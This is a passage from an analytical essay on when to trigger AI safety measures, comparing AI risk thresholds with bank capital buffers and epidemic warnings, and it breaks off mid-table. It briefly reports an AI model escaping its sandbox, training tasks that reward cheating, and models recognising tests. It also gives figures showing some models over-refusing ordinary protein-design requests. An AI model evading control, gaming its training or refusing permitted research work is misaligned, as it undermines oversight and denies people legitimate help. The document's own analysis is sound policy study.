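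OpenAI has put its gate later, at reinforcement learning. The largest such run that it held back in August 2026 was waiting for tests as well as repairs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI was using smaller training runs and tests to study how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before going ahead. Nobody can examine a model before training it, and testing on a smaller run is the best available substitute. It is only a partial one, since abilities can appear abruptly at a larger scale, and the September escape came less than a month after the large run restarted.

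The safety documentation that OpenAI called for in September would turn this kind of gate into a general requirement. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company thinks developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, have their own models attack the sandboxes before other models train in them, keep records that an AI agent can't alter, and run live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI also suggested "blocking thresholds" for how often a model recognises that it is being tested, which would be level triggers inside the gate.

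The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not pre-training or the use of finished models, so a developer that followed them could still create a very capable pre-trained model with weak security. Anthropic's gate holds back a new base model, but the company can still improve its existing models with reinforcement learning. A developer would need a check on both pre-training and reinforcement learning. In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so it was at least partly following its own September proposal. It had also concluded that frontier models should train without live internet access.

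Gates depend on somebody judging whether the evidence is good enough. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He prefers his group's proposed cap on research compute, which officials could enforce without settling whether a model is safe. But a cap only provides time, and a company could let that time pass without building the safeguards a gate would have required.

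## How many false alarms is an earlier trigger worth?

Acting earlier usually means acting on weaker evidence, so a company that acts early will sometimes adopt protections it didn't need. How many false alarms a planner should accept depends on how harmful each one is compared with a miss, and on how well the test distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones.

### Hits against false alarms

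Signal detection theory separates the quality of a test from the choice of trigger. The hit rate is the share of dangerous models that set off the trigger, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless models that do. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible trigger gives a curve, which runs from a trigger so high that no model sets it off to one so low that every model does. A test no better than a coin toss gives a straight diagonal line, while a good test gives a curve that rises steeply at first, because lowering the trigger catches most dangerous models before it flags many harmless ones.

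Suppose harmless models average 50 on a hacking test, dangerous ones average 75, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

| Trigger score | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real, if 5% of models are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50% | 0.6% | 81% |
| 70 | 69% | 2% | 62% |
| 62.5 | 89% | 11% | 31% |
| 55 | 98% | 31% | 14% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 9% |

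Lowering the trigger from 75 to 62.5 catches 39 more of every 100 dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 more of every 100 harmless ones. Lowering it by the same amount again, to 50, catches only 10 more dangerous models and wrongly flags 39 more harmless ones. Only a better test avoids this tradeoff, and tests usually become less accurate when they are used to warn further ahead, because today's scores predict next month's abilities better than next year's.

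The last column depends on the base rate, the share of all models that are dangerous. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a trigger with the middle row's rates, rounded to 90% hits and 10% false alarms, fires for 45 of the dangerous models and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. So 45 of its 140 alarms are real, or about one in three. People often expect nine in ten because they mistake the hit rate for the chance that an alarm is real.

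### When is an alarm worth acting on?

One real alarm in three may sound poor, but weather forecasters have a rule that shows when it is good enough. A town can salt its roads on a cold evening at a cost C. If it doesn't and ice forms, it loses L to accidents and delays. (L is a loss here, not the response time of the earlier formulas.) Salting costs C whether or not ice forms. Leaving the roads alone costs L on the icy nights and nothing on the others, which averages p × L if p is the probability of ice. Salting is therefore cheaper when C < p × L, or

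p > C/L.

L should include only the loss that salting prevents. If salt prevents half the accidents, L is half as large, and the probability at which the town should salt doubles. C should include every loss from a false alarm, including any loss of trust.

If an AI company's safeguards cost 5% of the loss they would prevent, an alarm is worth acting on when it has more than a one-in-20 chance of being real. The company would break even if it responded to 19 false alarms for every real one.

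The rule applies to the weakest model that sets off the trigger, not to the average one, so the company should not lower its trigger until only one alarm in 20 is real. In the example, 31% of the models above 62.5 are dangerous, but a model that scores exactly 62.5 has only a 5% chance of being dangerous, so 62.5 is already the best trigger. Over 1,000 models, responses and losses total 251 times C at that trigger, compared with 365 times C at either 55 or 70. If the loss were 100 times the cost of safeguards instead of 20 times, the best trigger would drop to about 56 and only about one alarm in six would be real.

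A trigger also has to do better than no test. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, explains in its guide to forecast verification that a planner without a forecast would either always act or never act, whichever is cheaper. A forecast helps most when C/L equals the base rate. The share of the possible saving it achieves is then the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 79% for the trigger at 62.5.

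The same trigger can do harm far from that point. If the loss from each missed model were 1,000 times the cost of protecting one, the five or so dangerous models that the trigger missed would cost more than five times as much as protecting all 1,000 models. If a hazard is severe enough and its safeguards are cheap enough, a company should leave the safeguards on permanently or set the trigger extremely low.

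### A cheap first step

Splitting the response into stages makes false alarms cheaper, which justifies an earlier trigger. Say that the loss is 100 and the full response costs 5, so a company that has to do everything at once should act at a probability of 5%. Now suppose it can prepare for 0.5, by drafting plans, reserving engineers and building a better test, and pay the other 4.5 only if the new test is positive. If that test also has 90% hits and 10% false alarms, the average cost of starting is

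0.5 + 4.5 × (0.9p + 0.1 × (1 − p)) + 100 × 0.1p,

where the last term is the loss from dangerous models that the second test misses. Doing nothing costs 100p. Starting is cheaper once p exceeds about 1.1%, less than a quarter of the original figure. On the hacking test, the trigger for preparing would be about 56. Roughly a quarter of harmless models would set it off, but most would cost the company only 0.5. This works only if the company can still finish the response between the second test and the hazard.

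Anthropic uses the same idea in the filters that screen conversations for dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a small filter that checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger filter, which needs roughly three times as much computing per exchange. The small filter can be oversensitive because it never refuses a request itself. On these figures, the two filters together need about 43% of the computing that the large one would need to check everything.

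### When nobody knows the probability

For a new danger, experts may agree only on a range for its probability. If that range is 1% to 20%, the loss would be 100 and safeguards cost 5, then acting costs 5 in every case, while not acting costs between 1 and 20 on average.

Planners can weight the probabilities in the range and compare expected losses, pick the option with the smaller worst-case loss, or minimise the largest regret. Regret is how much more they lose than they would have if they had known the probability and chosen the better option. Acting causes the most regret if the probability was 1%, because it leads to a loss of 5 instead of 1. Not acting causes the most regret if the probability was 20%, because it leads to a loss of 20 instead of 5.

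| Rule | Acting | Not acting | Favours acting while safeguards cost less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, all probabilities equally likely | 5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Expected cost, each doubling of the probability equally likely | 5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 4 | 15 | 10.5 |
| Smallest worst case | 5 | 20 | 20 |

Every rule favours acting, so planners who disagree about the probability, or even about how to decide, can still agree on the trigger. A sceptic who thought the probability was either 1% or 20% would have to put nearly 80% of the weight on 1% before not acting had the lower expected cost. The rules give different answers only when safeguards cost more. At a cost of 8, the second row favours not acting, and at 15 only the worst-case rule still favours acting.

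The worst-case rule is the easiest to abuse, since it depends entirely on the top of the range and anyone can propose a higher number. The regret rule also ignores everything between the two ends, but it accounts for the losses from acting needlessly. The expected cost rule uses the most information, but it requires weights that people will dispute. It seems best to publish the weights and check whether the regret rule gives the same result.

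### What is waiting worth?

The choice is rarely between acting now and never acting, because a company can also wait for a better test. Suppose a perfect test will be ready in three months. If the company waits, it pays for safeguards only if the model is dangerous, but it may suffer the loss before they are ready. Call q the chance that a dangerous model does its damage in the extra time without protection. Waiting is cheaper than acting now if

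p × C + q × p × L < C, or q < (1 − p)/p × C/L.

With a cost ratio of 5%, waiting is worthwhile if q is below 45% when the hazard probability is 10%, or below 20% when the hazard probability is 20%.

If the trigger leaves three months of spare lead time, q is zero and waiting doesn't delay protection. If the lead time only just covers the response, every month of waiting is a month without protection. Fast growth therefore reduces the value of waiting, even for an excellent test.

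The better test may also come too late. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress. But he thinks it may be impossible to get well-grounded answers about AI and weapons until models exist that clearly pose the danger, and that mature risk management could take decades. He wants companies to adopt rough commitments early and revise them often, as they do with their products. This approach is sensible where a commitment is easy to reverse.

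Nobody can recall stolen weights or a released pathogen, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. But precautions can also be hard to reverse, which is a reason to wait. A company can't easily recover the money it spends rebuilding a data centre, and a legislature can't quickly repeal a bad law. An early trigger is easier to justify for a filter, because the company can switch the filter off the day a test shows that the model is harmless. It is harder to justify for protection against the most capable states, which is expensive to abandon, but a company can at least start with the parts that would be useful anyway.

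### The biology safeguards of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both faced this choice in 2025, and both acted because they could not rule out the danger. Anthropic's trigger was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May but reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed the model didn't need them. The filters among these safeguards initially covered only biological weapons.

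OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. According to Fortune (2025), this was the first product that OpenAI rated "High" for biological risk, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice create known threats. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence of this. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several gains could together cross it even if each looked minor.

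The test results were mixed. On 108 questions about fixing laboratory procedures, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. On a virology test, every model, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human score, so the test could no longer show whether ChatGPT agent was more dangerous. Seven invited experts thought ChatGPT agent would greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. They expected a beginner to still need practical skills, and warned that the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

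*Risky Business*, a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI used almost the same wording in August for its next major model, GPT-5. It later extended the High rating to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first of its faster Instant models to receive it. The precaution has become permanent in practice, so its burdens continue.

### What the safeguards cost

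Averaged over all users, the burden of Anthropic's filters is small and has fallen quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers (2025)*, the study behind them, found that the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues then cut the refusal rate to 0.05% in a trial on live traffic. Their system used a fortieth of the computing of an intermediate version, which had used about 50% more than the first design. If the 23.7% figure carries over, the latest filters add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

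But most conversations have nothing to do with biology, so these averages hide what biologists experience. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein design requests. The requests came in sets of three that differed mainly in the target: a human protein with no biosecurity flag, a protein from a serious pathogen, or one from a listed dangerous agent or toxin. Counting refusals in the last group as hits and refusals in the first as false alarms gives each model a point on the curve.

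| Model | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 32.9% | 67 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 23 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.7% | 57.9% | 30 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 81.7% | 3.0% | 79 points |

Anthropic's false alarms on this test more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, although Opus 4.5 already had every possible hit. This result comes from one company's preprint and covers only protein design. The hits also include requests with a plausible research purpose, which a model might be right to answer. But it is hard to justify refusing three-quarters of the requests about ordinary human proteins.

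Wrong refusals can also increase the harm that the safeguards are meant to prevent. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers' work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. According to the same report, OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers.

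Better filters could reduce false alarms without letting more dangerous requests through. *BioSecBench-Refusal (2026)* traces many errors to filters that react to a request's wording rather than its biology, so they may refuse a routine task that contains a flagged keyword but miss a hazard hidden in a protein file. *BioTIER (2026)*, a comparison of 52 models, reports that models can refuse more high-risk requests without refusing more ordinary biology requests.

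Companies can also exempt the people whom false alarms hurt most. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run programmes that vet users for access to advanced abilities. Anthropic checks that an organisation is legitimate and has basic security and a good record, then keeps monitoring it. If the vetting is sound, this removes many false alarms and few hits.

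### Was it a false alarm?

The best check on the 2025 decisions is a trial that ran from June to August of that year, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either only the internet or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

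This is decent evidence of a false alarm. The models included Claude Opus 4 with its safety classifiers off, so the trial tested the model that had prompted Anthropic's safeguards. Participants also had an easier task than an attacker would, because they were given a working laboratory and all the materials. The organisers had assumed that AI would raise the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model, and people with AI became less convinced of its value during the trial.

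However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Across all the tasks, the AI group's success rate was an estimated 1.4 times the other group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for help. A determined attacker might do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

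*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a much larger effect than Hong's trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer, and 89.6% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The two results are compatible because AI models give novices knowledge and plans, but much of the difficulty in Hong's trial lay in the hands-on work. An attacker needs both knowledge and hands-on ability, so Hong's trial is closer to the hazard.

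Nine people finished, four with AI and five without. That split is about 0.4 times as likely if AI doubles a novice's odds of finishing as it is if AI makes no difference, and about 0.16 times as likely if AI triples them. A planner who gave a doubling a 20% chance before the trial should lower that to about 9%, and one who gave a tripling a 20% chance should lower it to about 4%. If safeguards cost 5% of the loss, the main result would justify switching them off only if nothing less than a tripling counts as dangerous. Neither company's definition, "significantly assist" or "meaningfully help", specifies how large an increase counts as dangerous.

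Hong and colleagues' evidence suggests that the hazard had probably not arrived by the summer of 2025. If so, the safeguards were early, but they were a false alarm only if the hazard also failed to arrive within the period they were meant to cover. Anthropic was preparing for "near future" models, which is too vague a period to test this against. Given what the companies knew at the time, switching on a removable filter was a good bet. The later tightening that produced so many wrong refusals needs a separate justification.

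Evidence from real use is unlikely to settle the question. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes accounts that Anthropic closed after users hid their location and the purpose of their work. One user had asked for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus. Anthropic does not know whether these people meant any harm, so nobody can count the closures as hits or false alarms. Planners would learn more from larger trials. On a standard approximation, a trial would need about 880 novices to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

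## What does the notice period in bank capital rules teach?

Bank regulators have already designed a trigger around a known response time, and they could test it on dozens of past crises. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, they wanted banks to build up capital before the next one. Warnings had to come early enough for banks to do that, but not so often that banks were always building up capital for crises that never came.

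A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested or left in the business as profit. It can absorb losses because the bank doesn't have to pay it back. Regulators require a minimum at all times, and they can demand an extra amount, called the countercyclical capital buffer, when lending across a country grows too fast. The buffer is normally at most 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, which are the bank's loans and investments with riskier ones counted more heavily. With a 1% buffer, a bank with £100 billion of these assets needs another £1 billion of capital. When a crisis arrives, the regulator drops the requirement, and banks can use the money to cover losses and keep lending.

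The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, published *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* in 2010. Under this guidance, a country announces an increase in the buffer up to 12 months before it takes effect, while a cut applies immediately. Banks need the year to retain profits or sell shares. A bank that had to raise the capital immediately would probably lend less instead.

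### Counting back from the year's notice

The signpost is the credit-to-GDP gap. Officials add up the debts of households and non-financial companies, including debts to lenders that aren't banks, and express the total as a percentage of GDP. Then they subtract the ratio's long-run trend. In the third quarter of 2006, for example, the UK's ratio was 140.7% and its trend 130.7%, a gap of ten points. The guide suggests no buffer while the gap is below two points and the full 2.5% once it passes ten. In between,

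suggested buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.

The Basel Committee worked back from the notice period to choose the two marks. Because banks get a year's notice, it wanted the gap to pass the lower mark at least two to three years before a crisis. It also wanted the lower mark to be high enough that the buffer would be zero in normal times, and the upper mark to be low enough that the buffer would be full before a major crisis.

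In the UK, the gap passed two points in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the crisis reached British banks, but it didn't reach ten until the third quarter of 2006. With a full year's notice, the last part of the buffer would have taken effect in the quarter the crisis began, and even a short delay in publishing the data would have made that part late.

The gap has been an unreliable signal in other countries. Japan's averaged about 12 points three to five years before its 1992 crisis but only 2.5 in the final year, so a regulator who followed the guide mechanically would have cut the buffer to almost nothing just before banks needed it. Germany's was about 11 points below zero in the year before 2007, because German banks had taken their risks abroad. An AI company that watches only its own models would likewise miss hazards from other developers' models.

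### Why regulators chose this signpost

In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) compared 15 possible signposts using data from 36 countries, some of it going back to 1960. They counted a signal as correct if a crisis followed within three years. For each signpost, they considered triggers that caught at least two-thirds of crises and looked for the one with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio (the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate).

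The credit gap did best, with a ratio of 16% at ten points. The ratio was 33% for credit growth alone and above 70% for bank profits and losses. Property prices gave an early warning but tended to fall well before a crisis, which would have led regulators to release the buffer too soon. Market prices for bank risk hardly moved until trouble started. An individual bank can also do little to manipulate a national total, whereas it has some control over its own reported profits. AI developers have far more influence over the test scores that would set off their own triggers.

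No indicator reliably showed when to release the buffer. The credit-to-GDP gap stays high after a crisis begins, because borrowers draw on existing credit lines while GDP shrinks. Britain's gap reached 23.8 points in early 2009, when regulators would have wanted the buffer released. Credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, crossed a high threshold in three of the four crises with data, but they gave so many false signals that they were almost useless as a warning. Drehmann and colleagues concluded that regulators would have to use judgement, especially for the release.

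The guide is therefore advisory. A country may set a different buffer but must publish the guide regularly and explain its decision. AI policies could easily copy this requirement, which would let outsiders check whether a company had good reason to move a threshold.

### How much worse is a missed crisis?

The two-thirds rule contains a hidden judgement about how bad a missed crisis is compared with a false alarm. Alessi and Detken (2011), in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, made that judgement explicit when they ranked warning signs for 18 countries. In their approach, a policymaker picks a weight w between zero and one for missed crises, and prefers the trigger with the smallest

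loss = w × share of crises missed + (1 − w) × share of quiet periods with a false alarm.

A signpost is worth using only if its loss is lower than that of always acting (1 − w) and that of never acting (w).

The weight is hard to choose in the abstract. *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012), a draft paper on early warning indicators, derives the same trade-off from how often crises happen, how much harm they do, how much of that harm a buffer prevents and how much the buffer costs. Crises came about once every 20 to 25 years in the 2011 study, so roughly one in eight three-year periods would end in a crisis. The table applies both methods to the 2011 study's results for the credit gap, and assumes that a regulator imposes the whole buffer as soon as the trigger fires.

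| Trigger | Crises caught | Quiet periods flagged | Best if w is | Best if the buffer prevents a loss of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 67% | 11% | 0.19 to 0.53 | 3 to 9 times its cost |
| 4 points | 83% | 29% | 0.53 to 0.60 | 9 to 11.5 times its cost |
| 2 points | 89% | 38% | 0.60 to 0.85 | 11.5 to 40 times its cost |
| Always on | 100% | 100% | Above 0.85 | More than 40 times its cost |

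Regulators who agree about the evidence can still want very different triggers. One who thinks a buffer prevents losses worth eight times its cost should wait for ten points, while one who thinks it prevents 12 times its cost should act at two. Drehmann and Juselius report that realistic assumptions cover an even wider range, including policymakers who care almost only about misses or almost only about false alarms. They therefore judge signposts by the area under the curve of hit rates against false-alarm rates, which doesn't depend on how anyone weighs the two errors. This is a good way to compare signposts, but somebody still has to choose that weighting before setting a trigger.

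The sloping guide makes this disagreement matter less. The suggested buffer is zero at two points and only about 0.6% at four, so the frequent false alarms at the low end require little or no extra capital. By ten points, where the buffer is full, the alarms are much more reliable. AI policymakers could copy this staged response more easily than they could settle on the right weight.

These percentages are based on only 36 crises. Sampling error alone means the true hit rate at ten points could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 80%. The range is probably wider, because several of the crises were part of the one that began in 2007, and because the researchers chose the best trigger using the same data they scored it on.

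### Too early is also a failure

A regulator needs more warning than the notice period, because data arrive late and officials usually watch a trend for a while before they act on it. To allow for these delays, Drehmann and Juselius ask for a signal at least a year and a half to two years before a crisis, though they accept one year in their own tests. Coudert and Idier (2017) want forecasts one to three years ahead, and argue that raising the buffer just before a crisis would make things worse, because banks would have to find capital as their losses began. A late AI safeguard seldom does such harm, and although it may come too late to prevent one theft, it still protects the next model.

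Drehmann and Juselius also set an upper limit of five years on the notice period. Booms are popular, and a regulator who restrains one for years while nothing goes wrong will face growing pressure to stop. The two researchers also want a signal that stays on once it starts, since officials won't act on one that keeps changing. Both requirements apply to AI, where the companies that would have to slow down earn large sums by continuing. Five years would be a strange limit in AI, but a trigger that fires long before any visible danger could lose support in the same way.

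The most accurate signpost may come too late to be useful. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2014) found that the credit gap was the best indicator well before a crisis, while the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, was best close to one. In a draft of the paper, the debt service ratio was extremely precise in the last four quarters before a crisis. But those quarters fall inside the notice period, so an increase in capital requirements announced then wouldn't take effect in time. A realistic trial of whether a model can help a novice make a weapon may also give an accurate result too late to act on.

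### A number that changes afterwards

Estimates of a trend are least certain for the most recent period, which is the one regulators need. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, compared the US gap as officials would have calculated it at the time with the gap calculated from later data. The revisions were as large as the gap itself. Edge and Meisenzahl traced most of them to the trend, because each new year of figures changes the estimate of what was normal in earlier years. Corrections to the credit and GDP data accounted for a smaller part.

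Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept that many criticisms of the gap have merit but argue that some misread the purpose of the buffer and its guide. The criticism that the gap is unreliable because its estimates are later revised has a fair answer. The 2011 study calculated each quarter's trend only from that quarter and earlier ones, so the rough early estimate was the one that caught two-thirds of crises. If the early estimate predicts well, it doesn't matter much that a later one differs. This answer is incomplete because the study used corrected credit and GDP figures, but the test did account for changes in the estimated trend, which are the larger source of revisions.

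AI planners should make the same distinction when estimates of growth change, as AISI's did for cyber tasks. Anyone who wants to test whether such estimates make good triggers should keep the first published figures and check what they would have led a company to do. Reassessing the old models with today's best estimate would make the trigger look better than it was.

A long boom can also raise the trend it is measured against. The UK's trend rose by more than 22 points between early 2001 and the third quarter of 2007, so credit had to grow faster and faster to keep the gap open. A rate trigger for AI has the same weakness if it compares this year's progress with last year's. After a few years of rapid growth, it would stop firing even though models were still improving at the faster rate. A fixed baseline avoids this, but the result can then depend on which years are chosen for the baseline,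 as it did with Anthropic's threshold.

### What happened in 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic gave regulators their first big reason to release the countercyclical buffer, but few countries had one to release. Sweden and Norway had the full 2.5%, Hong Kong had 2% and the United Kingdom had 1%. The United States, Japan, Germany, Italy and Spain had none in force. In the United States and Spain the credit-to-GDP gap was well below zero, partly because the boom before 2008 had raised the trend against which the gap is measured. The gap also could not have predicted the shock, which came from a virus and not from lending.

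The Bank of England's record shows how the timing rule delays increases in the buffer but lets cuts take effect at once. In March 2016 the Bank announced a buffer of 0.5% to start a year later, then cancelled it in July, after the vote to leave the European Union, before it had applied. It announced a new buffer in 2017, which reached 1% in November 2018. In December 2019 it announced a rise to 2% for December 2020. When the Bank cut the buffer to zero on 11 March 2020 because of the pandemic, that rise was still nine months away, so banks could release only half of what the Bank had decided they should hold.

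The cut took effect that day, but the buffer returned to 1% only in December 2022 and reached 2% in July 2023, 40 months after the release. Some of the delay was deliberate, because the Bank had promised banks time to recover, but the notice period meant that even a sudden decision to raise the buffer would have needed a year to take full effect.

### A buffer that needs no forecast

Some regulators have since stopped waiting for the credit gap to rise before requiring a buffer. Australia, Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom now aim for a buffer above zero in ordinary times, and the United Kingdom sets its at 2%. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) allows this but doesn't require it. The Committee's reason is that regulators can then release capital after any sudden shock, including one unrelated to credit. It adds that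 some banks are reluctant to use a buffer that still formally applies, and may lend more readily once regulators explicitly release it.

In the bottom row of the table, the buffer is always on. Drehmann and Juselius point out that acting in every period is the same as setting a permanent minimum standard, and that even an imprecise warning indicator can reduce how much a regulator needs to rely on such a standard. Britain combines the two approaches, with a standing 2% buffer that officials can raise if credit grows too fast.

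For AI, the case for a standing buffer looks stronger in one respect, since nobody has good hit rates for any AI trigger. But capital works against almost any loss, which is why money that banks had set aside against a credit boom was useful in a pandemic. Most AI safeguards only work against the hazard they were built for, so a filter for biology questions doesn't stop a thief from copying a model's weights. The closest equivalent to capital would be general readiness, meaning strong basic security, monitoring of everything models do inside the company, and engineers and computing power that managers can move to safety work within days. Such a reserve would have helped OpenAI in August 2026, when it was dealing with Hugging Face and Astra at the same time.

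### Does the timetable carry over to AI?

Bank rules tighten slowly and loosen fast because banks need to draw on the buffer in a crisis. AI safeguards have to stay in place during a hazard, so quick release is useful only after a false alarm, when a good test has shown that a model is harmless. Quick release suits filters, which are easy to switch back on, much better than protection against theft. Bank regulators also decide when to release all banks at once, while an AI company that lifts its own safeguard gains directly from the decision.

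A year's notice is also too long at the speed AI has been moving. British regulators would have had two years while the gap climbed from two points to ten. Over the same period, AI ability would double about eight times at the 89-day rate. If an AI planner copied the Basel Committee's margin for a six-month response, the first warning would come two to three times as far ahead, or 12 to 18 months before the hazard. For the 160-hour hazard used earlier, that would put the trigger between a little over two hours and about nine hours, at least as low as the corrections for slow testing, bad readings and sudden jumps suggested.

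Notice is worth giving for AI safety measures that take time to build, but a regulator can stop the dangerous activity in the meantime. Bank regulators barely have this option, because if all banks stopped lending until they had enough capital, they would cause the recession that the buffer is meant to prevent. The losses from pausing AI training until those measures are in place, by contrast, fall mainly on the developer and its customers.

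A notice period can also encourage companies to rush to act before a rule takes effect. Capital rules avoid this because the buffer applies to all of a bank's relevant loans, old and new, so lending more during the notice year only raises the amount of capital the bank will need. An AI law should likewise cover every model still in use, because a law that covered only models trained after its start date would give companies a reason to train as much as possible beforehand.

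The Basel rules also deal with competition between foreign and local banks. When a country raises its buffer, other countries require their own banks to apply it, up to 2.5%, to loans made in that country. Otherwise, foreign banks could take business from local ones and keep the boom going. A bank's own regulator can demand more if it finds the other country's buffer too low, but it can never demand less. AI has no equivalent, and a company that responds early to a trigger can lose customers to one that doesn't. A country that copied the bank rules would apply its AI rules to any model sold there, wherever the developer was based. That would deal with competition for customers, but not with a foreign developer that kept a dangerous model for its own research.

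The evidence is the hardest thing to copy. Regulators could choose between triggers of two points and ten because they had 36 crises to test them on. AI has had incidents but no catastrophe of the kind the triggers are meant to prevent, so nobody can say what share of such events a given trigger would catch. Planners can test triggers against lesser milestones, such as those in hacking, but there are only a handful. AI tests also stop distinguishing between systems once scores near the maximum, whereas credit meant much the same thing in 1970 as in 2007.

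## What do epidemic and disaster warnings teach?

Bank regulators had 36 crises to learn from. American weather forecasters can see more tornadoes than that in a bad week, and a city in an epidemic gets new figures every day. The people who issue these warnings can find out how often they are wrong, and some have moved their triggers as a result. Epidemics also pose the same timing problem as AI, because infections can double several times while officials are organising a response.

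### Hospital triggers in Austin

Austin, Texas, told its residents to stay at home on 24 March 2020, and the state made the city start reopening on 1 May. City leaders expected another wave and asked researchers when to shut down again. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) recommended tracking daily COVID-19 hospital admissions, averaged over seven days. Admissions were less biased than confirmed cases, which depended heavily on how many people the city tested, and they came sooner than deaths, which occurred weeks after infection.

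Chicago had to impose restrictions before its hospitals were nearly full, because a lockdown doesn't help people who already have the virus. Patients there entered intensive care about ten days after their symptoms began, and up to 24 days after infection. *Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation* estimates that the number of patients in intensive care in the city would keep rising for about two weeks after new restrictions began, and that stricter measures could not make up for a late start. The trigger therefore has to be at half of capacity if the number of patients doubles in those two weeks, and at a quarter if it doubles every week. This is the buffer formula used earlier for AI, with beds in place of task lengths.

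Duque and colleagues went further than the formula and simulated the whole epidemic. Their model split Austin's population into ten groups by age and health risk, and tracked infections, hospital admissions, recoveries and deaths in each group. They fitted it to five weeks of local hospital data, and assumed that a lockdown cut transmission by 90% and the relaxed state cut it by 40%. They then ran 300 simulations that differed by chance, and looked for the triggers that gave the fewest days of lockdown with at most a 1% chance of overfilling the hospitals.

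The best triggers were 80 admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and 215 a day after that. The later trigger could be higher, probably because many people in the model would be immune by then, so a third wave would subside without another lockdown. In nearly four-fifths of the simulations, peak occupancy was between 80% and 90% of the hospitals' 3,240 beds. A more cautious trigger of 50 admissions a day would also have protected the hospitals, but it would have added over 150 days of lockdown.

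These numbers assumed that people at high risk could avoid 95% of their usual exposure. If they managed only 80%, the triggers fell to 30 and 110, and the expected time in lockdown rose from 135 days to 346. The precise triggers therefore depended on a guess about how people would behave.

*Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) replaced the on-off lockdown with four stages. Austin would tighten its rules when daily hospital admissions passed 10, 20 and 120. The researchers designed the system to protect intensive-care beds, which would run out first, and gave each day in a stage ten times the penalty of a day in the stage below. They compared this system with four other policies in simulations of the year from October 2020.

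| Policy | Trigger for the strictest stage | Median days in that stage | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
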